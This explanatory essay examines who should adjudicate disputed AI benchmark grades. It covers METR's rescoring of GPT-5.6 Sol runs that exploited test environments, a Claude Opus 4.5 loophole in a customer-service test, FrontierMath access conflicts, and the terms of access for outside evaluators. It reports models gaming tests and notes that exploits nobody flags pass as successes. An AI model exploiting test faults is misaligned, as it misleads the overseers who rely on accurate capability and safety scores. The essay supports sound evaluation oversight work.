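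Developers also dispute individual grades. In a customer-service test, Claude Opus 4.5 found an indirect way to give customers changes that it should have refused under the rubric, and the benchmark marked this as a failure. Anthropic called the behaviour "loophole exploitation" in the model's technical documentation and "creative problem solving" in the launch post, both quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.5*. Both descriptions are fair, and an adjudicator would have to decide whether the test was about helping customers or following the policy.

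### Passing by exploiting the test

The hardest runs to judge are those in which a model passes by exploiting a fault in the test environment or using a method the task forbids. Reviewers can disagree about the score even when they agree on what the model did.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has published scores under several rules for such runs. Its best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, the task length (in human expert time) at which it expects a model to succeed half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the model attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve relating its success rate to task length. Software and staff flag runs that may have exploited the scoring. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide on any rescoring before METR calculates the result.

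METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected a higher rate of exploitation than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. It reported the model's time horizon under three rules. The table also applies these rules to an invented test of 100 runs, with 40 honest passes, 20 exploiting runs and 40 failures.

| Treatment of exploiting runs | Invented test | Sol's 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
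|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 40% | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 50% | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | 60% | More than 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate for Sol is more than 20 times the lowest. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR normally counts a run as a failure if the model used an exploit, which puts Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos.

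Each rule depends on an assumption about what the model would have done if the loophole had been closed. Counting the runs as failures assumes it would have failed every time, which underrates a model that could have done the work but took an easier route. Counting them as successes assumes it would have succeeded every time. Leaving them out assumes it would have done as well on them as on its other runs of similar length, which is unlikely if it looks for loopholes mainly when it is stuck. For Sol, leaving them out also removed all the data on several long tasks that strongly affect the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide.

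METR, the outside evaluator, considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol's abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models, but it had to rely on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI, Sol's developer.

Counting exploiting runs as failures is a sensible default for a product claim, because customers want the work done properly. For a claim that a model is *not* dangerously capable, it is the most lenient choice, because it gives the lowest estimate of what the model can do. A developer should therefore register a rule for each kind of claim and publish the scores under all three rules, along with the share of runs that exploited the test. It is better still to close the loophole and rerun the affected tasks, so that the developer measures how the model performs without the exploit instead of assuming it. METR believes the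 wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model exploits a test, so every model needs the same wording.

All three rules also depend on finding the exploits, because a run that nobody flags counts as an ordinary success. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged passes would help estimate how many exploits the search had missed.

### What OpenAI can see of FrontierMath

A developer that pays for a benchmark's questions can have a conflict of interest before any model takes the test. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns the original 300 problems. It has the statements and solutions for 250 of them, but only the statements for the other 50, which form the holdout set. Epoch AI can test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share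 the problems with anyone else.

Epoch AI also needed OpenAI's permission to name it as the sponsor. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but OpenAI agreed only before it launched its o3 model. Epoch AI's first disclosure left out who owned the problems and who could see them. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about the arrangement, although the contract allowed Epoch AI to tell them that an AI company was paying. Epoch AI has acknowledged that it should have been more open with them and has promised to disclose such agreements from the start.

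With disclosure, mathematicians can decide whether to take part, and readers know to treat OpenAI's scores with some care. But disclosure doesn't change what OpenAI can see, and readers can't work out how much to discount a score.

If OpenAI had trained a model on the solutions, that model should do better on the 250 problems than on the 50 in the holdout set. But with only 50 holdout problems, the standard error of the difference is nearly 8 points for a model that solves about half of each set, so only a gap of 15 points or more would be distinguishable from chance. OpenAI also has the holdout problem statements and could hire mathematicians to solve them.

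None of this shows that OpenAI trained on the problems, and the later corrections to FrontierMath are mild evidence that it did not do so on a large scale. A model that had memorised the answer key would have reproduced the key's mistakes and lost marks when Epoch AI corrected them, but all the scores rose after the corrections.

The holdout doesn't prevent biased corrections, however. A company that can read the solutions can look for errors in the problems its own model failed and report them. Its rivals can't do the same without its permission. Together, its reports would be a one-sided audit, covering only its own model's failures.

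### Five possible adjudicators

| Adjudicator | Expertise | Access | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Knows the model and harness best | Has every transcript | Low, since it gains or loses from the ruling |
| Benchmark author | Knows what each question was supposed to test | Has the answer key, but may need the developer's transcripts | Fair, but may defend its own questions or need a developer's money |
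| Paid contractor | Can supply specialists in almost any subject | Sees what the client provides | Limited, since it wants more work |
| Independent evaluator | Strong on AI testing, less even across subjects | Negotiates with the developer | Good if it takes no payment, though it still needs access |
| Government institute | Strong on security, and may have classified knowledge | Needs an agreement, unless a law gives it more | Good towards companies, but open to political pressure |

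METR is funded independently of AI companies but relies on their cooperation for most of its evaluations. It takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but companies have given it access and free use of their models. IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) reports that METR gets its funding from individuals, charities and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and refuses donations from AI companies and their employees. METR carried out 12 of the 15 model evaluations it lists in partnership with developers. The other three covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen. An evaluator that needs a company's help to test its next model has a reason not to anger that company, even if the company doesn't pay it.

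The categories also overlap. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's new outside assessors, studies how models work internally, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

Government institutes already test some models before release. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that the US and UK institutes had worked with the company on key risks, and that OpenAI's outside assessors had received early and near-final versions of o3. A government institute is the only adjudicator in the table that a legislature could empower to demand transcripts. Until then, it negotiates for access, as METR does.

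### The terms for outside evaluators in late 2026

Earlier arrangements gave evaluators weaker rights than it might seem. When METR tested Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR says their review changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

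In October, Anthropic announced that METR would get "employee-like access" and publish its own risk assessments (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Anthropic says evaluators must have expertise and be independent, which rules out holding equity in the company. Anthropic can't veto a report, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture (quoted in Сизов, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, 2026).

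OpenAI then made separate agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in November. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describe two of them. Mowshowitz quotes more details of Apollo's terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
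| Size or length | Six staff | Six weeks | Six staff for four months |
| Access | About the same as Anthropic's own risk assessors | A handful of models, selected evaluations and many past transcripts | Selected models, training data, evaluation results and monitoring systems |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
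| Limits on publishing | No veto | No results on models that only OpenAI uses | Findings from talks with employees need OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent evidence |
| What the evaluator can disclose about the limits | Whether it thinks a redaction was justified | Which requests OpenAI declined, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions | How redactions and refused confirmations limit its conclusions |

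OpenAI can also ask for delays. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company's principles for assessors, published in September, include time to fix problems before publication. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for "responsible disclosure periods". A delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could use. It is harder to justify for a grading error, because attackers can't use one, and if the delay ran past launch day, news coverage would carry the wrong score.

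Critics have focused on access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce writes that its access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objects in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors have narrow scopes and can't read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that the restrictions could leave Apollo unable to reach a definite finding.

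Anthropic's terms look stronger as written, but the right to publish a conclusion is less useful without the evidence for it. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

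A committee of the UK Parliament asked for the missing material. In a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) refused on the company's behalf because the information could help other AI developers, but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day in a letter of the same title, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December and pointing out that a reason not to publish the material does not justify withholding it from a parliamentary committee.

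### Would these terms settle a dispute over a grade?

The terms in the table cover what evaluators may see and publish. They don't give anyone the power to decide whether an output counts as correct. An evaluator that disagrees with a grade can publish its own view, subject to redaction, but the terms don't require OpenAI or Anthropic to change the score.

Transluce has the most detailed route for complaints. Disagreements about "access, redactions, or other conditions" go to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also approach the committee directly, and the committee will receive the unredacted report. A dispute about a reference answer doesn't obviously fall under those categories. The committee also may not be fully independent of the company. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign website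 critical of OpenAI, nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. That count covers the foundation's whole board, so the overlap on the committee itself could be smaller.

Evaluators could still find grading errors under these terms. Transluce will examine the quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception, and can read many of the transcripts behind them. METR plans to search OpenAI's largest training run for misconduct that the company's tests and monitors missed. That means checking cases the first graders passed, which a developer hoping for a clean safety result has least reason to do. But Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI keeps for internal use, so the public won't hear about any mistakes it finds in those scores.

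One extra clause would close much of this gap by letting the evaluator draw its own random sample of accepted and rejected outputs, see the full transcripts, and rule on each output in writing. The developer would either adopt the corrected score or publish it beside its own with an explanation. This needn't expose trade secrets if the model's reasoning is logged the same way as a private question.

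### Dividing the work

There is a good case for letting developers lead corrections, because they hold the transcripts, understand their harnesses and often see a fault first. OpenAI's staff found the broken tasks in two leading coding benchmarks. OpenAI's monitoring also detected misconduct by Sol, which the company then shared with METR. METR took that openness as a good sign that OpenAI could catch worse behaviour. If developers had to wait for an outside ruling before fixing an obvious bug, they would publish more wrong scores or stop looking for bugs. Outside review is also slow. METR's time-horizon evaluations typically take at least one or two weeks, and in May 2026 METR had not published figures for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

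Independent evaluators also make mistakes, so they need correction logs as much as developers do. In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical error that had affected its measurements, but the one-line entry in its list of updates doesn't give the scores before and after.

The case for outside rulings is strongest when the evidence leaves room for opinion and the developer has a lot at stake. Blinded committees likewise matter most in trials where doctors know the treatment and the outcome is subjective. If a program misread "£6", the error is easy to check, and a developer can fix it and log the change. It is harder to establish whether a run exploited the test or whether a question is too ambiguous to keep. On those questions, even an honest developer may lean towards the convenient answer without noticing, and readers can't tell an honest developer from a dishonest one.

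Different people can report scoring errors and rule on them. The developer, or anyone else, reports suspected errors and supplies the evidence. The benchmark's author explains what the question was supposed to test, and an evaluator without a stake in the result rules on the disputed cases. For a claim that a model is safe, the evaluator should spend at least as much effort on the model's failures as on its successes, because the developer has little reason to check whether answers showing a dangerous capability were marked wrong by mistake. The evaluator also has to choose part of the sample itself. If it sees only the cases that the developer sends, it can't correct errors the developer leaves out, just as a clinical committee can't rule on a stroke that nobody reported.
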